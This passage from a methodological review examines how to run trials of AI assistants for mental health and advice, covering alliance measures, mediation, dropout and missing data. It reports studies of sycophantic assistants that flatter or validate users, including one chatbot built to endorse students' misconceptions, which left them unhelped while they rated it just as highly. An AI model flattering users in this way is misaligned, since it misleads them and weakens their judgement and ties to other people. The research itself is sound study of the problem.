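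In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 160 adults to two weeks with either the usual rule-based version of Woebot or one that used generative AI. Neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version. When asked to guess, about two thirds of each group seem to have chosen the generative version, so participants could hardly tell the two apart.

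The researchers counted how often users confirmed that the chatbot had understood their problem. In one exchange, the chatbot suggested that a stressful day had left the user feeling down, and the user agreed. Users confirmed 98% of the generative version's attempts to show understanding and 69% of the rule-based version's. Yet bond scores were similar in both groups after three days and after two weeks. Satisfaction was also similar.

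Being understood more accurately therefore did not lead to a noticeably stronger bond. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference, and the researchers, who all worked for Woebot's developer, had planned only to describe the results. They also left out the questions on goals and tasks, so the scores could not show whether the generative version led people to choose better or worse goals.

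### A chatbot compared with group therapy

In a much larger trial, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list (*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026). After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen about 2.2 points more with Kai than in either of the other groups, and depression had fallen 2.0 points more with Kai than on the waiting list. The lead author is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to Dolan (*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, 2026).

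*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (2026), by the same team, covers 977 students and appears to describe the same trial in more detail. Average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai, but rose from about 7.5 to 8.7 in both other groups. More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other students getting worse. Kai may have protected its users during a stressful period, but the form of group therapy it outperformed on anxiety did no better than waiting.

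The group sessions had about 20 people each. Although anxiety rose in this arm, 91% of participants said the sessions were helpful. Other results partly supported their view, since depression and well-being changed more favourably than in the waiting-list group.

To measure alliance, the researchers adapted 15 questions from a scale for rating counsellors. The questions covered warmth, empathy and professionalism, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). They concern the helper's manner, which is closer to Bordin's bond than to agreement on goals and tasks. Dolan reports that students rated Kai just as warm and professional as the group therapists. Kai's users also became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy, which could mean they no longer needed it or that Kai was taking its place.

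The researchers then tested whether alliance helped explain the improvement. According to ReachMD, students who rated Kai more highly used it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.31), and those who used it more had larger falls in symptoms (−0.58). The paper's abstract gives −0.58 as the coefficient for alliance instead of use, but ReachMD's description fits the reported indirect effect of −0.18, which is the product of the two coefficients.

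Both links are associations among Kai's users. Students who already felt better may have warmed to Kai and written to it more. Students determined to improve may have written more, rated Kai more highly and done other things that helped. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026) likewise found that people with a stronger alliance used chatbots more often, though not for longer at a time. It draws no conclusion about cause.

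In the team's second paper, students who sent 100 more messages than others had anxiety scores roughly one point lower at the end, after adjusting for their initial anxiety and loneliness. The paper also proposes that loneliness led students to send more messages, which in turn lowered their anxiety, but it labels this analysis exploratory and unplanned. Two randomized trials give reason to doubt that sending more messages lowered anxiety. In both the Japanese trial and Limbic's trial of its therapy app, AI got people to do more, but their symptoms did not improve more than those of the comparison group.

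The group therapy arm gives another reason to doubt that warmth explains Kai's success. If students found Kai and the therapists equally warm, warmth cannot easily explain why Kai's users became less anxious than the students in group therapy, unless it worked differently in the two arms.

### Why random assignment does not settle mediation

A mediator is a step through which a treatment has its effect. A mediation analysis usually estimates how much the treatment changes the mediator (*a*) and how much the mediator changes the outcome among people who received the same treatment (*b*). The indirect effect is *a* × *b*. In the simplest case, the direct effect is the total effect minus the indirect effect.

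Random assignment gives a fair estimate of *a* and of the total effect, but not of *b*, because people aren't randomly assigned to feel a strong alliance. In the pooled data from Flückiger and colleagues (2018), alliance correlated with outcome about as strongly in randomized trials (0.24) as in other studies (0.25). Neither correlation shows that a stronger alliance causes better outcomes, even though one comes from randomized trials.

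The table shows how this can go wrong in an invented trial. One assistant is warmer than the other and also includes a useful exercise. Half the people in each arm have a forgiving colleague, which lowers their stress and improves their mood, so they rate the assistant more highly. Alliance has no effect on stress.

| Arm | Colleague | Alliance (1–5) | Final stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | Unforgiving | 3.0 | 18.0 |
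| Plain assistant | Forgiving | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Warm assistant with exercise | Unforgiving | 3.5 | 16.5 |
| Warm assistant with exercise | Forgiving | 4.5 | 14.5 |

The warm assistant raises average alliance by 0.5 points and lowers average stress by 1.5. Within each arm, one more point of alliance is associated with 2 fewer points of stress. The estimated indirect effect through alliance is therefore 0.5 × −2 = −1, or two thirds of the benefit. The true share is zero, because the exercise caused the entire reduction in stress.

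Researchers could have adjusted for this by asking about the colleague, but they can't ask about everything. They can estimate how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to explain away the result. In this example, it would have to account for the whole association between alliance and stress within each arm, as the colleague's temperament does.

Measuring alliance before the symptoms change reduces the risk of getting cause and effect backwards. It doesn't remove the problem in the table, because the colleague was forgiving from the start.

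A stronger approach is to vary the suspected cause. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) gave 263 patients feedback written by an AI or a human and told them, truthfully or not, which had written it. This design can separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of believing that a person wrote it. Researchers can't set a user's alliance directly. They can only change something that should affect it, such as the assistant's tone, which may also affect how much people disclose or how seriously they take advice.

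### Using alliance scales in a trial

Alliance scores are still useful if researchers don't treat them as a measure of benefit. A low score on goals might show that an assistant misunderstood what people wanted, and a sudden fall might show where a conversation went wrong.

Researchers should report scores for goals, tasks and bond separately, because an overall score can hide differences between them. *Does the Quality of the Working Alliance Predict Treatment Outcome in Online*, a study of online therapy for trauma, found correlations of 0.09 to 0.29 between clients' task scores and various kinds of improvement. The correlations were 0.09 to 0.27 for goals and −0.12 to 0.19 for the bond. With only 40 clients, these differences could be due to chance, but the bond is also the part that flattery seems most likely to raise.

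None of the three parts covers useful disagreement, so researchers could add questions about whether the assistant pointed out something the user had overlooked, whether it told her when it thought she was wrong, and whether this helped. Researchers would have to validate these questions too, because a user may call an assistant "honest" for telling her that everyone else is to blame. One check is to compare her answers with how often the assistant disagreed with her.

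Observers can also rate the alliance from transcripts. In psychotherapy, observers' ratings correlate with outcome at 0.22, close to the 0.25 for clients' own ratings. Observers are not being flattered themselves, but they may still mistake smooth agreement for a good working relationship.

Researchers should measure alliance early, perhaps after the second or third conversation, and measure symptoms at the same time. They can then test whether alliance predicts further change in symptoms or only reflects change that has already happened. The later symptom questionnaire should cover only the time since the alliance rating. The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so researchers would have to wait at least that long before using it for the follow-up.

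Researchers should test separately in each arm of a trial whether early alliance predicts later improvement. For example, in a trial comparing an assistant that agrees with users to one that questions them, early alliance might correlate at 0.25 with later improvement in the questioning arm and not at all in the agreeing arm. That would suggest that a high alliance score means something different for each assistant. Detecting such a difference reliably would take about 245 people in each arm.

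Similar correlations in both arms would not make the average scores comparable. Flattery could raise every alliance rating in one arm without changing the correlation, as it can with satisfaction ratings. The company would still have to compare how stressed people were in each arm, or how many were working with their colleagues again.

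## Trials that vary flattery and warmth

When users like an assistant and also do well, the cause may be its advice, its pleasant manner or both. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning users to versions of the same assistant that differ only in how much they flatter people, or only in how warm they are.

### Crossing manner with content

Varying manner and content in the same trial shows what each contributes. Suppose 400 people with a conflict at work take part for a month. Half get useful content, in which the assistant prompts them to consider the colleague's side. The other half get empty content, in which it asks an equal number of questions about details such as how long the project has been running. Within each half, the assistant praises 100 people for their insight and patience and speaks to the other 100 in a neutral tone. It never praises anyone for being right about the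 quarrel, because that would change the content as well as the manner. The scores in the table are invented.

| Content | Manner | Satisfaction (0–10) | Stress after a month (0–40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Neutral | 6.5 | 15 |
| Useful | Flattering | 8.0 | 15 |
| Empty | Neutral | 6.0 | 18 |
| Empty | Flattering | 7.5 | 18 |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the other. Satisfaction averages 7.75 with flattery and 6.25 without it, so the main effect of manner is 1.5 points. The main effect of content is 0.5. Useful content lowers stress by 3 points, and manner makes no difference to it. A company that compared only the flattering, empty assistant with the neutral, useful one would find users one point more satisfied with the empty one. If it released that version, its users would be 3 points more stressed than with the useful one.

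Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose people who keep hearing how wise they are stop taking the prompts seriously, and stress in the useful, flattering arm ends at 17 instead of 15. Useful content then lowers stress by 3 points with a neutral manner but by only 1 point with flattery, so the interaction is 2 points. The main effect of flattery is a 1-point rise in stress, which is the average of a 2-point rise with useful content and no change with empty content.

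This design can test both main effects with relatively few people because everyone in the trial counts towards both. Testing an interaction takes more people because it compares two differences, each with its own error. If the standard deviation is 6 points, researchers need about 280 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point main effect, and about 1,130 for a 2-point interaction.

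In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested 804 people in a two-by-two design. Each person read about a dispute posted on the online forum Reddit and imagined being the poster, whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply by GPT-4o that either took their side or didn't, written either in the model's usual style or in the style of a close friend. People whose reply took their side rated their behaviour about 2 points more justified on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The friendly style didn't affect either measure.

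Style did affect what people thought of the AI. A friendly tone seems to have raised trust in the AI's morals by about 0.4 points when the AI told people they were wrong, and lowered that trust slightly when it took their side. Participants were imagining someone else's quarrel and read only one reply, so style may matter more in a long conversation about a person's own life.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports a trial in which 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an assistant. The assistant either moved towards their opinion or kept to a balanced view, and either complimented them or stayed neutral in tone. The main finding was that agreement increased trust when the tone was neutral but reduced it when it came with compliments. Averaging over tone would have hidden much of this effect. People apparently notice flattery when praise and agreement come together,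 but take plain agreement as sincere. The trial measured trust after one conversation, so it can't show which version would have benefited people most.

### Checking that the versions differ as intended

A manipulation check tests whether the versions of an assistant differ in the way the researchers intended, and only in that way. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people rated a warm chatbot at 5.66 for warmth and a neutral one at 4.78, which was still above the middle of the scale. A trial of these two chatbots compares a very warm chatbot with a fairly warm one, so it may underestimate the effect of warmth.

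Changing one feature of an assistant can also change another. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied an assistant's warmth separately from how far it tailored replies to the user's context, but tailoring alone made a neutral assistant seem warmer. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, a chatbot designed as a supportive listener scored 12.0 for responding with empathy, compared with 7.4 for standard GPT-4. The two scored about the same on empathic understanding (13.0 and 12.9), so any difference in results would reflect kind words more than feeling understood.

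Users can rate a chatbot's flattery with a validated questionnaire. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher than those designed not to be. The scale separately measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People who found a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less (correlations of about −0.3), and people who found it excited tended to trust it more (about 0.25). Two trials of flattery could therefore get opposite results if they changed different parts of it.

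Researchers often have a language model do the judging instead, which is cheaper, but the model can misclassify good listening as flattery. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote people's replies to be more receptive, beginning each one by showing that the writer had listened. An automated measure of sycophancy flagged almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive.

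For *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) built two chatbots to help students find errors in machine learning programs. A hidden model first identified the student's misunderstanding. The sycophantic chatbot then endorsed it, while the other was free to correct it. In one of the more careful checks of this kind, the researchers ran both chatbots before the trial on 80 questions that contained a misunderstanding and 80 that did not. A model acting as judge rated the sycophantic chatbot more validating on 90% of the questions with a misunderstanding, and its ratings showed no significant difference on the others. The two chatbots also scored about equally on computer science tests.

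Each of 24 students then used both chatbots, on different programs. They achieved about 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and about 5% with the sycophantic one, indistinguishable from none. Yet they rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. The researchers had encouraged students to state their theories about the errors, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with than it might get in ordinary use. The corrective chatbot also had hints drawn from the solutions, so the gap between two ordinary assistants would probably be smaller.

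### Three weeks with an agreeing assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, all using GPT-4o. They instructed the sycophantic assistant to agree with users and support their views. GPT-4o tends to validate people without being asked, so for the neutral assistant they had it write an ordinary reply, then used the model a second time to remove any validating language. For the challenging assistant, they inserted a hidden exchange in which the user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone and format.

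The researchers tested the assistants beforehand, had a model judge a sample of the real conversations, and asked participants how validating and how challenging their assistant had been. All three checks indicated that the assistants behaved as intended.

Three short studies came before the long trial. In the first, 228 people rated what they wanted from a conversation about a personal problem, and valued emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77), but valued information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic one gave them more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but no more information. In the third, 592 people discussed a problem with an assistant and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner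 or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

In the three-week trial, 1,364 people used one of the three assistants or none. Those with an assistant held 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, choosing from 16 topics. Every topic involved a possibly unwise action, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support is most likely to do harm in such cases.

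On ratings of the conversations alone, the sycophantic assistant clearly did best. People who used it felt more understood than people in the other two arms, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the assistant kept no memory between conversations.

The sycophantic arm did not differ significantly from the neutral arm on three of the trial's four primary outcomes: how well understood people felt by others (d = −0.08), how humble they were about their own opinions (d = 0.01), and how favourably they rated themselves against the average person (d = 0.06). The fourth was where people preferred to take personal problems. Both groups still preferred people close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic arm (d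 = 0.19).

The exploratory result described earlier was that people in the sycophantic arm were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (d = 0.20), meaning that the average person in that arm was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral arm. People in both arms spent similar amounts of time with others. The researchers suggest that friends and relatives seemed less understanding compared with an assistant that always seemed to understand, but their evidence is a mediation analysis, which can be confounded despite random assignment.

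Participants' emotional well-being did not differ between the three assistants. The trial therefore provides no sign that three weeks of flattery made people unhappier or that the support they enjoyed did them lasting good.

In a separate study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues had found a clear effect on people's judgements of their own conflicts, but their live experiment did not include a neutral assistant, and the two teams asked different questions.

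In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled assistants and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people enjoyed a more sycophantic assistant less than an ordinary one and found it less useful. They gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money, choosing how much to share with a stranger and predicting stock prices. Each person stated an initial leaning, then decided after talking to the ordinary assistant, after talking to the more sycophantic one, or without any conversation.

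This result is consistent with the 54.6% if people like roughly as much validation as assistants already provide, which the ratings collected by Naveed and Fain also suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues removed validation from their neutral assistant, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann added more to an ordinary one.

Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison between people who talked to an assistant and people who had no conversation is the strongest evidence that an imperfect assistant can still help. The ordinary assistant offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no conversation, although 82% of 249 researchers surveyed had expected such advice to drive them further apart. Accuracy also rose by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. Extra sycophancy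 weakened the convergence but did not push people further apart than they would have been without AI. Users may learn from the arguments while allowing for some bias, though that is probably easier in an investment task than in a quarrel with a colleague.

### Warmth in five doses

A trial with only two levels of warmth cannot show whether more is always better. If satisfaction is highest at a moderate level, a comparison of the extremes might find almost no difference. Drug researchers deal with this by testing several doses and plotting the response to each.

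Evenly spaced levels of flattery are hard to create by instruction. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* used five levels, and people perceived an especially large jump between the third and the fourth. Naveed and Fain's two sycophantic personas both validated users in 94% of their replies on one test, although the more extreme one accepted users' framing of a situation more often (72% versus 59%).

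Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled the dose of warmth more precisely by using a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add to them to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues trained one on pairs of warm and cold replies and applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. At positive doses the model joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and behaved as though it wanted a relationship with the user. At negative doses it was cold and formal.

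In a calibration study, 297 people rated conversations at different doses of steering. Perceived warmth rose linearly with the dose, and the replies stayed coherent. The steering was also hard to undo. When simulated users asked for a change of style, steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models given their personality through instructions.

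Higher doses made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. Over a slightly wider range of doses, from −1.5 to 1.5, its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. The trial therefore shows the combined effect of a warmer manner and more agreement.

The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also used a factorial design, separately randomising whether people discussed personal matters or politics and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

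Averaged over the month, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, and 5.4 points more likeable. The moderate dose of 0.5 was the most popular. But the gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as people tired of the warm versions and came to like the cold ones more. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed throughout (0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 2.3).

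As a measure of attachment, people rated each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, slightly faster with the warm ones. Much of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose the assistant. Their sense of being understood fell during the month, so they had not come to feel closer in every way. People with warm versions also rated their interest in future AI companionship 5.8 points higher.

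Questionnaires can exaggerate attachment, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, people could leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the assistant. About 44% said goodbye, with no significant difference overall between the warm and cold versions.

Warmth made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into one score for each. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough that even a modest effect is unlikely. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

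The evidence that a month of conversations brought no benefit at all is weaker. The researchers compared people who talked to an AI for a month with another 1,506 people who had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. Those willing to talk to an AI every weekday may have more free time or be lonelier, for example. Emotional health was about the same in people who discussed personal matters for a month as in people who did so once, but differences between the groups could hide a benefit. The same problem affects the finding that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session.

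Kirk and colleagues also looked for participants who liked their assistant less over the month but grew sadder about each week's ending. They regard this pattern, which 23% of participants showed, as a sign of dependency. It was more common with warm versions. The number needed to harm was 23, meaning that about 4 more people in every 100 showed the pattern. The number needed to harm was 11 when comparing people who discussed personal matters with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one.

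"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern, because any fall in liking combined with any rise in sadness counted, and nobody diagnosed the participants as dependent. Someone could meet the definition by becoming slightly bored with the assistant and a little sorry that the study was ending. The result is a reason to run longer trials with clinical measures of dependency.

### When to measure the outcome

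A company that compared Kirk and colleagues' assistants in a single session would have seen an 11-point lead for warmth, almost three times the lead after twenty sessions. If both trends continued linearly, the lead would disappear after about 12 more sessions, although it might level off before then. Developers who train assistants on ratings of single conversations may therefore make them warmer than users will want after a month. But users of Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic assistant felt more understood over time, so not every kind of appeal fades.

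Some benefits also take time to appear. A user who learns to ask colleagues what they knew about a deadline may not benefit until the next quarrel, months later. *Impact of contextual factors on patient outcomes*, a review of treatments for back pain, describes a trial in which patients educated about their condition had significantly less pain than other patients, but only at the 12-month follow-up. Other benefits fade, as the effects of the Hong Kong chatbots did within weeks. Researchers who measure only once could miss a late benefit or mistake a brief one for a lasting one. It is better to measure several times and choose one of those measurements in advance as the primary outcome.

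Measuring people only on their last day of access is a poor choice, because they may be sad or annoyed about losing the assistant. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had people talk to the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for 21 days, and surveyed them at the start, during the trial, on the last day and four weeks later. The final survey measures which effects remain without the chatbot. That is the right test for an assistant meant to teach a skill, but if people would go on using the assistant, researchers also need to measure its effects during continued use.

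In trials with repeated measurements, a trend can be significant in one arm and fall just short in another even when the two are nearly the same, so testing each arm separately doesn't show whether the trends differ. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports how often people asked an assistant subjective personal questions over three weeks. The rise was statistically significant with a sycophantic assistant (p = 0.03), but not with a balanced one (p = 0.19) or a challenging one (p = 0.06). A direct comparison found no sign that the trends differed (p = 0.99), so these results don't show that flattery made people more reliant.

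### How far these results apply

Most of the effects in the long trials are small. Social satisfaction fell by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, a change few people would notice in themselves. Small average effects can still matter if they persist and hundreds of millions of people use an assistant, but the trials lasted only three or four weeks, which is too short to find out whether the effects grow, level off or disappear.

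Both long trials also paid people to keep talking to the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a bonus for completing all 12 sessions, and Kirk and colleagues paid one for each completed week. Outside a trial, people will use an assistant less if they find it tiresome, and may use it for hours if they enjoy being flattered. Payment keeps use similar across arms, which makes the comparison fairer but removes one of the main ways flattery might do harm, by increasing use.

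Participants also chose from a list of situations instead of raising whatever was troubling them that day, and Ibrahim and colleagues selected situations where flattery would be risky. The effects could be smaller in a normal month of questions about recipes and spreadsheets, or larger for someone in a crisis.

The models were also old. Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Llama 3.1 was well behind the leading models when Kirk and colleagues tested it. Newer assistants may flatter more subtly, or give advice good enough to outweigh the flattery. Neither trial varied the quality of the advice, so neither can show how much flattery would reduce the benefit of good advice.

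### Trials in which warmth helped

The strongest evidence that warmth can help comes from medicine. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* describes a trial by Kaptchuk and colleagues of 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome. Two groups received sham acupuncture, with a device that only seems to pierce the skin. One group had a practitioner who said little, and the other had one who was warm, attentive and confident. Symptoms improved more with the warm practitioner. A third group stayed on a waiting list, according to *Catechol-O-Methyltransferase val158met Polymorphism Predicts Placebo Effect in Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, a genetic study of some of the same patients.

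The warm practitioners also mentioned their long experience with the treatment, so part of the gain may have come from higher expectations. Patients reported all the outcomes themselves, and they may have wanted to please someone who had been kind to them.

A two-by-two trial gave back pain patients either a real electrical current or a placebo, and either limited or increased interaction with the therapist. *Effectiveness of the addition of therapeutic alliance with minimal intervention* reports that patients improved more with increased interaction, even when the current was a placebo. The trial followed them only for a short time. In the review of back pain treatments, 8 of 12 randomised trials found less pain when researchers improved features of care such as the relationship with the therapist. Six of those eight changed more than one feature, so they can't show that warmth alone was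 responsible.

There is less evidence about assistants. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of an exercise-coaching chatbot. One avoided empathy, one had GPT-4o's usual empathy, and one detected remarks such as "I could have done better" and answered them as a health professional might. Thirteen people tried the versions over six weeks. They often found the version without empathy more engaging and useful, though they had trouble telling the versions apart. Yet their step counts rose more on average with the more empathetic versions, and their intention to follow the advice grew faster with the most empathetic one.

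With 13 people, one participant's holiday or injury could change the result. If a larger trial confirmed it, warmth would be helping people who did not credit it with helping, and a company relying on ratings would have removed it. The larger trial would need to keep the coach's readiness to agree the same in every arm, for example by having each version give the same verdict on whether a missed workout mattered. Otherwise, a friendlier coach might also accept excuses more readily.

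## Dropouts, missing answers and unequal use

A coach that accepts excuses may keep users who would quit a stricter one. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial similar at the start, but they may no longer be similar once people begin to leave.

### Stopping use and stopping answering

Attrition can mean that people stop using the assistant but still fill in the questionnaires. This need not damage a trial, because people give up on assistants in ordinary life too, and researchers can still find out how everyone fared. Attrition can also mean that people stop answering, whether or not they still use the assistant, which leaves gaps that no analysis can fill with certainty.

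*Retention and Engagement in Culturally Adapted Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a review of 23 studies, reports how many participants were lost to follow-up separately from how many did not finish the treatment. The medians were 18.4% and 18.7%, but the two groups were not necessarily the same people.

Stopping use of an app can even be a sign of success. Lopez-Alcalde, Wieland and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials of mHealth Interventions*, point out that someone may learn a relaxation exercise from the app and then practise it without the app. Her recorded use would then fall to zero, although she is still doing the exercise.

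*Uptake, Adherence, and Attrition in Clinical Trials of Depression and Anxiety Apps* (2025) pools 79 trials. About 92% of people given an app opened it at least once, and 62% did the required amount of work. 18% did not complete the assessment at the end of treatment, and 28% did not complete the later follow-up. Some trials had much worse results than these averages. In the trial that *Digitally managing depression* describes, half the participants had dropped out by the eighth week, most of them before the second week.

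In *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that 41 trials of mental health chatbots lost an average of 21.8% of their participants. Attrition was 18.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.6% in longer ones. Their search ended in June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Some newer trials of general assistants have kept more people. The three-week trial of flattery lost 15.7%, and 95% of participants came back in the UK trial of personal advice.

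Unequal dropout between the arms usually harms a trial more than high dropout overall. In the app trials that Kraiss and colleagues pooled, 28.0% of people dropped out of the app groups and 23.7% out of the comparison groups. Jabir and colleagues found that the odds of dropping out were 1.33 times as high with a chatbot as without one in long trials, and 1.22 times as high in short trials, though the difference in short trials could be due to chance. Dropout may be higher with a chatbot because users can get tired of it, while people on a waiting list have a reason to stay in touch.

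The people who leave may also differ from those who stay. In the Hong Kong trial of ten short chatbots, Tong and colleagues lost significantly more people from the chatbot arm than from the other arm by the last follow-up. Across both arms, those who left had started with an average depression score of 9.6, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed. If the same was true within the chatbot arm, its remaining users had started out less depressed than the full group randomly assigned to it. The researchers did no exit survey, so they don't know why people left.

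### How flattery affects who leaves

People can quit a candid assistant before it has had time to help them, and keep using a pleasing one that doesn't help. In a hypothetical trial, researchers assign 200 people to each kind of assistant and count how many are less stressed after a month. Everyone who stops using their assistant also stops answering the researchers' questions.

| | Candid assistant | Flattering assistant |
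|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 200 | 200 |
| Finished | 120 | 180 |
| Finishers who improved | 72 (60%) | 90 (50%) |
| Everyone, if no dropouts improved | 36% | 45% |
| Everyone, if 40% of dropouts improved | 52% | 49% |

Among users who finish the study, 60% improve with the candid assistant and 50% with the flattering one. If the researchers count every dropout as unimproved, the flattering assistant leads by 45% to 36%. If they assume that 30% of dropouts improved on their own or with other help, the two tie at 48%. If they assume 40%, the candid assistant leads by 52% to 49%.

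Comparing only people who finished the study is unfair to the flattering assistant if it was pleasant enough to keep people who were not improving, while similar people quit the candid one and were left out of its results. Counting dropouts as failures is unfair to the candid assistant if more people quit it. This rule, which researchers often call cautious, gives a low estimate for each group, but it lowers the estimate most for the group that lost the most people. A developer could therefore improve a product's result by making the product more pleasant, without helping anyone.

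Without any assumptions about the dropouts, the candid assistant's true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 76%, and the flattering one's from 45% to 55%. The candid assistant could therefore be anywhere from 19 percentage points worse to 31 points better.

### Counting everyone assigned

An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the arm the researchers assigned them to, whether or not they used the treatment. Someone who never opened the candid assistant still counts in the candid arm, even though it can't have helped her. The analysis includes her because random assignment balanced only the full groups of 200. If the researchers remove the people who gave up, those who remain may be the more patient and motivated ones.

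Intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of offering an assistant, which an employer or health service needs to know before paying for one. This effect is usually smaller than the effect of using the assistant. Lopez-Alcalde and colleagues cite a review of 99 studies of health apps in which people followed the treatment as intended 56% of the time on average, and 3% in the worst case.

The intention-to-treat rule determines whose results to include in the analysis, but it does not fill in missing answers. Kraiss and colleagues found that 67% of app trials reported an intention-to-treat approach, but rated only 47% as having a low risk of bias from dropout. Linardon, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological quality in randomised clinical trials of mental health apps*, found little improvement in trial quality over the years, but some evidence that intention-to-treat analysis and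 modern methods for missing data had become more common.

Researchers do better to prevent missing answers than to correct for them later. They can keep sending questionnaires to people who have quit, pay them for answers instead of for use, and offer a shorter form or a phone call. *Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia”* reports an 18-month trial in which the researchers carried out 117 of 650 final interviews by telephone. Without those calls, they would have lost many more people than the 42% who left the app arm and the 38% who left the other arm.

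Lopez-Alcalde and colleagues also advise planning for missing answers when choosing the size of a trial. If a trial needs 64 people per arm and the researchers expect to lose a quarter, they should recruit 86 per arm. The extra people restore the trial's precision but don't correct any bias, because the people who don't answer may still differ from those who do.

### Why answers go missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Answers are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with the people who were asked, as when a server fault deletes one questionnaire in ten. The remaining answers are then a fair sample, and the only effect is that estimates are less precise.

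Answers are called "missing at random" if their absence depends only on things the researchers have recorded. Suppose severely stressed people drop out more often, but among people who were equally stressed at the start, those who leave do as well as those who stay. Researchers can then correct for the missing answers by adjusting for starting stress.

Answers are "missing not at random" if, even among people whose recorded data are the same, whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been. For example, someone may stop using the candid assistant because it made her feel worse, or because she made up with her colleague and no longer needs it. Answers are likely to go missing this way in trials of flattery, because an assistant's manner affects both how people feel and whether they keep using it.

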